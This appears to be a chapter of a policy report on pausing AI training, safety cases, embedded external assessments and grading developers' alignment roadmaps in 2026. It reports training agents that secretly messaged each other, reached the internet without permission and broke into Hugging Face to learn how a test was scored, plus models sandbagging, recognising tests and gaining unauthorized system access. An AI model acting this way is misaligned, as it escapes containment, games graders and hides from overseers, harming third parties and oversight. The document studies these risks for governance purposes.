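
In July and August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to stop training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many were stuck on tasks that might have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

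OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two months of warnings. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a software service they all used. By late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages there and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, and tests resumed before the leaders handling the problem understood that agents had been using it to communicate. Agents were online again by 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI started stopping the tests only on 19 July, when an alert revealed suspicious activity on its own systems.

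The sample misalignment trigger would have stopped the relevant runs in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, if the team's observations had reached someone with the authority to stop the runs. OpenAI's monitoring system could have helped too, but nobody had applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

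OpenAI slowed its work in response to both the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The table combines OpenAI's own accounts with Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI stopped it immediately after the incident. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. |
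| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | OpenAI paused it for two weeks. |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | It was still on hold on 26 August. |
| Training and testing of Astra | Some continued under the strictest security. Much of the rest stayed paused, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to secure environments first. |
| Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | These continued. |

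OpenAI had specified some of this in advance. Its Preparedness Framework had a "critical" threshold for hacking. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, listed loss of control as a risk and had a section on responding to serious safety incidents. But neither of OpenAI's August statements cites an earlier rule that determined which work would stop, for how long, or what evidence would allow it to resume. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond the Preparedness Framework.

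An early version of that framework was stricter as written. Karnofsky cites its rule that OpenAI could not further develop a model still rated "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI has since revised the framework. Continuing some Astra work under tight security might have satisfied even the old rule, but this is hard to judge because OpenAI's August statements don't give Astra's risk rating after safeguards.

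OpenAI has since adopted a rule that closely resembles an if-then commitment. If its monitors raise an alert of the most serious kind and responders can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in July OpenAI resumed testing while still uncertain. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

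OpenAI paused work on two other occasions in 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had resumed training by late October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

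These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop expensive work without being forced to. They are weaker evidence that it would stop when it should, because all three followed a visible failure. A model that produced misleading alignment research might never cause a visible failure.

### Safety cases as the safeguard

A developer worried about weapons can install filters, but no single safeguard makes a model aligned, so the commitment could require a safety case instead. Companies in other industries have long used safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developing AI models as well as releasing them. Covering development matters because agents that OpenAI had not yet released attacked Hugging Face.

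On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarises the details. The documents should cover three subjects:

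- *Alignment training:* how the developer finds and repairs faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment:* how the developer isolates the model and keeps attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. It must also keep records that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring:* how the developer detects known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

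Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish what it learned.

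The last two requirements are especially useful for an alignment plan. A developer could list in advance the discoveries that would invalidate its case and treat each one as a trigger. For example, if the case relies on reading the model's written reasoning, the developer should stop the run if it finds evidence that the model can manipulate that reasoning.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its documents may fall well short of them for some time. It was still introducing the guidelines internally when it published them. One executive who objects can stop a run, which is a real protection, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and may face the same pressure to approve it.

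The dissent report also depends on employees feeling free to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI dismissed all three of them from its safety and alignment staff and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. This is their own account of a disputed event. A developer could reduce the worry by having an outside organisation write the dissent report.

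### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

The hardest part of applying this structure to alignment is that nobody agrees on what counts as passing. A team can test a weapons filter by trying to get past it and reporting whether they succeeded, but no comparable test shows that a model is aligned. "Acceptable levels" of misalignment risk could therefore mean almost anything.

The best reply is that a developer can set pass marks for the evidence instead. Suppose a repaired model gets 1,000 independent chances to break out of a test environment and never does. If its true rate of breaking out were 0.3 percent, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no escapes, because

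(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The developer could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.3 percent in those conditions. Whether that is good enough depends on how the developer uses the model. If agents face similar situations 10,000 times a week, a rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 30 escapes a week.

Test results depend heavily on the conditions. OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during the hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test could also pass. So the pass mark is a minimum for resuming work, and people still have to judge whether the whole safety case is convincing. Agreeing on what counts as failing is easier, because almost nobody thinks a developer should carry on as usual while its agents are hacking other companies.

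**The ability that triggers a commitment may also help the developer meet it.** A developer can build a weapons filter without using a model's knowledge of weapons, but a model that can speed up AI research may be the best available alignment researcher. Shutting it down completely would remove that help just when the developer most needed it. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

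The developer can stop training a more capable model while the existing one keeps working on alignment. OpenAI did something similar in August when it moved safety and alignment work into secure environments first. If there is evidence that the existing model is misaligned, the developer should use an older one. This would probably slow the research, but Sonnet 5's repairs to an early version of Opus 4.8 suggest that a slightly weaker model can still be very useful.

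**A model may underperform on tests.** Sometimes the testers are at fault, as when Anthropic left out basic techniques in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends giving skilled researchers enough time to get a model's best performance, and setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. Neither measure would reliably stop a scheming model from holding back.

Deliberate underperformance is a smaller problem for the alignment research trigger than for the capabilities research one. If a model hides its ability to find errors, the developer won't hand over the task, so the developer loses some help but doesn't rely on a schemer. For capabilities research, the developer should measure the speed of its real projects as well as the model's test results. A model that held back on both wouldn't be speeding up research at the time, although it could start later. The developer could also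 copy Anthropic's approach to sabotage reports and apply the safeguards to every model clearly more capable than a named earlier one, without waiting for a test to prove that a model is dangerous.

**Rivals may not stop.** Karnofsky suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause that lets a developer abandon its promise if a company without similar rules is close to building a more capable model. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI added a related provision in 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a close race, a company could almost always find a reason to use such a clause.

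A stricter clause would require the developer to show an outside reviewer its evidence about the competitor and to announce within a week that it had used the clause. It would also list protections that the developer must keep whatever its rivals do, such as monitoring its agents and having people check their work. These protections cost far less than stopping all training.

A long pause would be much harder for one company to sustain. Karnofsky expects voluntary promises to fail when enough money is at stake, and thinks regulation will be necessary, probably with international coordination. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on successive limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check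 to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Developers could start with a shared promise that is easier to define, such as stopping any run in which an agent breaks out of its test environment and telling the others how it happened.

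## Independent review of alignment research progress

When OpenAI announced its automated research intern, the company itself had written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. An outside reviewer's judgment could have been more convincing, but only if the reviewer had enough access and the freedom to publish. Outsiders gained much more access to developers in the second half of 2026, but so far they have used it mostly to check whether models are safe and safeguards work, rather than whether alignment research is making progress.

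### Models, procedures and progress

A review of a model covers what one AI system can do and tends to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, outside groups tested it for scheming, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work, among other things. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4.

In a review of procedures, reviewers assess whether the developer would notice a problem and respond properly. METR did this when it judged the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report to be weak evidence. Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", in which they examine the tasks and rewards a model trained on, saved versions of the model from different points in its training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

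A review of research progress assesses what the developer can do about alignment that it couldn't do at the last review, and whether that is enough for the models it plans to build next. A developer with a safe model and careful procedures could still do badly on such a review. Its current model might be too weak to cause much harm, while its methods for supervising a stronger one might not have improved in a year.

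The nearest thing to a progress review so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated how fast the company's research was moving but measured progress in capabilities, not alignment. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to recursive self-improvement, and some people in the field called for new regulation. A similar estimate for alignment would let people compare the pace of alignment and capabilities research.

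### The parts of independence

Calling a reviewer "independent" can mean several things, so it is better to ask five separate questions:

- *Who chooses the reviewer?* A developer can avoid anyone who has criticised it before.
- *Who pays?* A reviewer that lives on the developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy.
- *Who sets the questions?* A review can answer every question correctly and miss the biggest problem because nobody asked about it.
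- *What may the reviewer see?* This includes people as well as documents, since staff often know which documents matter.
- *What may the reviewer publish?* Someone also has to decide what happens when the developer objects to a passage.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its conflict-of-interest rules have many gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a developer's competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly prohibit the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

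Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

A longer disclosure form and a ban on job offers during a review would deal with most of this. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. Evaluators know that the developer may not invite them back if they write a harsh report. Disclosure doesn't remove that pressure, but a fixed appointment would reduce it, because the developer couldn't end the arrangement after one harsh report.

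Excluding everyone with past ties to the developer would probably leave too few reviewers. Only several hundred people work full time on technical AI safety, so moves between organizations are to be expected. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. A rule could reasonably exclude people with a current stake in the developer or a recent job there, and require everyone else to disclose their ties.

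### What access can reveal

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal records. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

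That detail about motive is useful to alignment researchers. If the agents had sought only the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on securing those answers. The agents' interest in the scoring suggests a problem with what they learned in training. It also fits earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

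Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might sabotage its successor inside the company long before anyone outside could use it. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested.

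An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to internal models, data and staff. After the break-in, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, offering "employee-like access".

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table compares their assignments as the organisations announced them.

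| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine the methods that align and control them, and would anyone notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
| METR | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did OpenAI miss? | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
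| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains? | The model's internal activity | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

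Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make confidently before it continues to develop frontier AI. They concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model trying to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control them:

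1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. No model has attempted it while working inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Checking these claims takes very different amounts of access. Apollo could examine the first claim for a single training run, but the third covers everything the company's models have done at work. An assessor who sees one project's records can find a counterexample to the third claim but can't confirm it.

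METR has the most freedom to set its own questions. Within the chosen training run, it decides what to look for and can change direction as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of how well its monitors work.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work, since Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, if the report is right, Goodfire isn't ideally placed to assess OpenAI impartially.

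Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, the answers to the five questions are mixed. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, though it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The subject of the assessment is fixed, but Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, which begin in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

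All four assignments examine models or procedures. Transluce's comes closest to a review of progress, because a developer can't measure improvement in alignment with tests that miss deception. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027. If Transluce repeats some of its checks then, it could report whether OpenAI's tests have improved.

### Redactions, employees' statements and disputes

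OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

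If OpenAI removed every number from a chapter, Apollo could say so, and readers would know to be suspicious. That gives readers some protection, but they would still have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing the numbers, just as they previously had to trust OpenAI's.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and has a similar right to describe OpenAI's restrictions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to follow automated alignment research. Developers can use their newest models for research months before releasing them, so the systems doing the most important alignment work may be the ones Transluce can't publish results about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

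Apollo also can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. But if the engineer says a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting, there may be no record, and Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

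Some rule of this kind is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But attestation gives the company the most control over evidence about its own decisions. Six people told Kahn that the Superalignment team never received its promised computing power. Under this rule, an assessor who heard the same thing from all six could not have published it without the company's agreement or the computing records.

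Under OpenAI's protocols, Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly. This is better than letting the team under review make the final decision. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's governing structure, so nobody outside that structure can order the company to hand over a document.

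The protocols also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. During a cooling-off period, someone who has left one side of a review may not take up certain work on the other. This would address the job offer Bak-Coleman imagines if it stopped an assessor from joining the developer soon after writing the report. A period of a few weeks would do little, because the developer could make the offer privately and wait.

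### The dispute over employee-level access

The assessments fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and isn't on the pre-approved list.

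Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that messages show what staff are worried about. An assessor who can only request documents is unlikely to ask for one that nobody has mentioned.

Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues argue that unclear rules about working with outside organisations make it harder for those organisations to hold the company to account. That is plausible whatever the reasons for the dismissals, because employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

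OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, but that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. He finds OpenAI's account of the commitments plausible, and he is glad the programme exists at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it.

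Some limits on access are reasonable, because an assessor with a full employee account could see trade secrets, customers' information and security weaknesses unrelated to alignment. Pilots are also a sensible way to find out which kinds of access are useful. But neither point explains why an alignment researcher should need prior approval to talk to an alignment assessor.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the pilot's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions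 continued.

The word "initial" may matter, because Apollo's assessment has two stages and OpenAI could widen access later. But for the first stage, OpenAI's announcement had listed access to several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. One part of one model's training would be much less than that, and Apollo could hardly begin to assess the claim about internal use with it. A memo by Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment.

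According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It accepted them anyway, presumably because some access was better than none. The weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that the assessor can only complain publicly or leave, and if it leaves, nobody does the assessment.

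The dispute matters beyond the pilot because it affects the case for public oversight. Faisal notes that OpenAI has resisted such oversight by arguing that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. That argument is weaker if those organisations don't get the access they need to evaluate the models.

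### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside review of some risk reports. It also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from Anthropic's management and helps elect the company's board.

With a written requirement, unlike a pilot, outsiders can see when the company has skipped a review. Involving the trust may also help with choosing the reviewer, because the trustees have less reason than an executive to prefer a friendly one, especially if they can appoint someone management would have rejected. But the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, much as the Safety and Security Committee is part of OpenAI's.

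A risk report is an argument that the danger from current models is acceptable. A reviewer can test that argument thoroughly without learning whether Anthropic's alignment methods are improving or which projects have failed. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could also miss this information if the company asked them only about risk, but employee-level access would let them look at research records without negotiating for each one.

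### Peer review of the research

Reviewers also need to know whether individual results are good. Scientific journals have traditionally relied on unpaid experts to review papers and kept their comments private. The Alignment Journal, a journal for alignment research, pays its reviewers and publishes summaries of their reviews.

Paying reviewers should help because the few people qualified to judge papers in this field are busy. The summaries may be even more useful. Readers of an ordinary journal learn only that the reviewers accepted a paper, while in a summary the reviewers can explain that they found the experiment sound but doubted that it applied to larger models. Someone writing a safety case could then cite the result only for what it supports. The summaries would be more useful still if reviewers stated whether they had rerun the code or only read the paper.

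Peer review alone can't measure a developer's progress, because the developer chooses what to submit. A company might publish five excellent papers in a year and say nothing about forty failed projects, including repeated failures on the problem that matters most. A progress reviewer could correct for this by choosing internal results at random and paying experts to review them to the same standard.

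### Proposed terms of reference for a progress review

In this invented example, a public body appoints the reviewer for two years, from applicants who have disclosed their ties to AI companies. Several developers pay into a common fund, which pays the reviewer regardless of what the reports conclude. No one on the review team may discuss a job with the developer under review during the appointment or for a year afterwards.

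**Questions.** The reviewer answers five:

1. Which milestones has the developer met, missed or changed since the last review?
2. Which alignment problems can it now handle that it couldn't handle then?
3. Have its methods kept up with its models?
4. How much of its AI-produced research holds up when someone else repeats it?
5. Which lines of research has it abandoned, and why?

The third question needs a particular kind of test. Suppose the reviewer plants hidden aims in copies of the developer's January and July models, then has the developer's agents search for them with the methods available at each date. The agents and their computing budget stay the same, so that better agents don't get mistaken for better methods. The results, also invented, might look like this:

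| | Aims found in the January model | Aims found in the July model |
|---|---|---|
| January methods | 80% | 50% |
| July methods | 90% | 65% |

The research has advanced, because the July methods do better on both models. But the developer now finds 65 percent of the aims in its newest model, down from 80 percent in January, so its methods have not kept up with the growing difficulty of checking its models. A developer that published only the rise from 50 to 65 percent would mislead readers.

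The reviewer needs a large sample. With 20 planted aims for each result, the typical random error in the difference between 50 and 65 percent would be about 15 points, as large as the difference. With 200, it would be about 5 points. Planting that many aims takes a lot of computing power, so the developer should set it aside in advance.

The developer gives the reviewer a list of every alignment project it has started, including those that failed, with the computing power and staff time each one used. The reviewer picks 20 results at random for outside experts to reproduce. The reviewer may read the alignment teams' internal messages and interview any team member without prior approval or a manager present. It doesn't need copies of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or access to customers' conversations, which removes some of the security objections to giving it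 the same access as an employee.

Developers will object that independent review takes up researchers' time, and that staff may avoid risky projects if an outsider is counting failures. The reviewer should therefore ask what the team learned from a failed project, and not treat a low success rate as a fault, because a team whose projects all succeed may be choosing easy ones.

**Frequency.** Reviews take place every six months. If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow almost threefold between reviews. With annual reviews, it would grow eightfold, and the findings could be out of date before anyone acted on them. The developer needs an extra review before giving AI systems a new kind of alignment task that affects safety decisions.

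The staffing looks manageable. Apollo's pilot, at six people for four months, is 24 person-months. Two reviews of that size per developer each year would occupy four people full-time, or 20 people for five developers.

The reviewer publishes its report within 60 days of finishing the work. The developer has 14 of those days to request redactions. It may request them only for trade secrets, security weaknesses, personal information or information that would help someone build a weapon. The body that appointed the reviewer settles any dispute. The answers to the five questions cover internal-only models as well as released ones, and nobody may redact them.

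The reviewer may publish an employee's statement without the developer's attestation if a second employee independently confirms it or the records support it. The developer can print a reply in the same report. If the reviewer can't answer a question, it writes "unable to determine" and states what access it requested but didn't get.

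## Grading, revising and enforcing a published plan

A reviewer can't report that a developer missed a milestone if the developer has already rewritten it. Suppose a developer promises that its agents will find 80 percent of planted errors by June, and by May they are finding 65 percent. If the developer can edit the plan freely, it can change "80 percent" to "most" and announce success a month later. But if nobody could change the plan, a developer that had promised in 2024 to build better sparse autoencoders would have had to keep building them after Google DeepMind's researchers found that they did little for practical tasks.

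Rigid rules can also make a developer grade itself less honestly. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's old scaling policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A plan therefore needs rules that let the developer change a target but make the change easy to see and hard to disguise as success.

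### Anthropic's roadmap and its change log

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its scaling policy requires it to maintain, is the best real test of such rules. It has had dated goals since February 2026, and the company has publicly graded and revised them. Anthropic intends the roadmap to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, because many of the goals require departments to work together, and a public target makes it harder for any of them to put the work off. It also intends the roadmap to share its thinking about safety practices, so that other developers might copy them and policymakers and customers know what to expect. Anthropic may change the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

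Anthropic logs each change with a date and keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). The log even includes the correction of a mistyped deadline.

Anthropic met its earliest goals more or less on time. On 29 March, three days early, it finished an internal report on how long to keep customers' data. By 2 April, a day after the target, it had started two long-range security projects. It had promised to follow the data report with either a new goal or an announcement that it wouldn't set one, and on 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, because "other internal processes" would put enough pressure on staff.

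That may be true, but outsiders can't see those processes. A goal that no longer helps coordinate staff may still be the public's only way to follow the work. Informing outsiders is part of the roadmap's second purpose, but Anthropic's explanation addressed only whether a new goal would help as a forcing function.

One of the security projects was to design a research environment with extreme protections, such as isolated networks. The first stage, a list of the necessary components with a rough estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It said it wanted the same people to work on a broad set of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to make the company safer sooner. It also said it had doubts about whether isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

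This is a good example of how to postpone a goal. Anthropic announced the delay before the deadline, gave a reason that security experts could dispute, and set a new date. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project. It had built prototypes and listed the necessary controls but had done little on physical security, which was part of the project's original description. Readers can discover this only because Anthropic disclosed it and kept the old text. A developer that wanted to hide a failure could use "broadly" to cover much larger gaps.

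The clearest success was in red-teaming, which means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. In February it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders together by January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It finished on 6 October. Its automated system attacked three generations of filters with eight test questions. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

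Anthropic wrote down the test in advance, which makes the result much more convincing than OpenAI's announcement about its research intern. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic made that judgment itself. Beating the best submission on each question also doesn't quite show that the system finds as wide a range of weaknesses as hundreds of people do. An outside expert could have settled this by comparing the two sets of findings without knowing which was which.

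Some changes are harder to classify. Anthropic had promised to update the public version of Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its models to have, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If it revised the document on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the deadline for publishing the new text would move from the start of April to the end of August. A change that can give Anthropic several extra months is more than a clarification, though there is a sensible reason for it, because a draft affects nobody until a model has learned from it.

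### The alignment goal

The only goal under the roadmap's alignment heading, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was due on 1 October 2026. The table compares the goal's main parts with the grades Anthropic gave itself on 19 October.

| What the goal required | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution in step with the version used in training | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | Ran the check at first, then stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching |
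| Assess models' behaviour, using interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests alone reveal | Assessments are in place, and all recent system cards (the reports published with new models) include interpretability evidence |
| Thoroughly attack its own arguments that its models are aligned, probably by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models | Done and published, but "not as extensively as we had intended" |

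Anthropic then retired the goal while it reflects on "which goals are most effective for alignment". It promised to publish more of its thinking, without giving a date, and to keep updating the public constitution in the meantime.

A sympathetic reader would call this an honest correction. Anthropic volunteered that it had fallen short on one part, which nobody outside could otherwise have known. It also stopped a check that seemed to be wasting effort, as a good plan should allow. Some of the work continues under another goal, due in January 2027, which is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including training that departs from the constitution.

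Anthropic has been candid about worse failures. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in its August report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict.

A critic would answer that Anthropic has made itself less accountable for alignment. On the day it retired this goal, it added two dated policy goals and expanded its security goals, so it could evidently write new targets when it wanted to. It also retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, when it already knew how it had done. The roadmap's promise about weakening goals depends on whether a goal is dropped for being badly designed or for being hard to achieve. Outsiders can't tell which happened here, because Anthropic had fallen short on attacking its own arguments.

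The check on training data is also weaker evidence than it appears. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a problem that was there. Suppose one training example in 1,000 badly contradicted the constitution, and the check read 2,000 examples and recognised half of the bad ones. The chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.001 × 0.5)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 percent. Anthropic could have planted some bad examples to measure how many the check caught, and published the result when it ended the check.

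The lack of a replacement is more worrying because Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Arguably, these problems show that the old goal was aimed at the wrong things. If so, they also suggest that a new goal should measure things like how often a model takes a harmful shortcut when its task is nearly impossible.

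Both readings are partly right, but the critic's matters more for a plan to automate alignment research. The grading was candid, and ending one check may well have been sensible. But ending it left Anthropic with dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, and none for alignment. The roadmap still listed no replacement in late November.

Elsewhere in its documents, Anthropic still assumes that the work will happen. By the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" and other measures to uphold the constitution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also lists alignment assessments among the company's plans for that stage. But according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and one of its sources was the goal that Anthropic has now retired.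 It is unclear how much of the commitment remains.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is costly and a sign that the company takes the problem seriously. Outsiders would still need a stated alignment goal to judge what the company achieved with the extra time.

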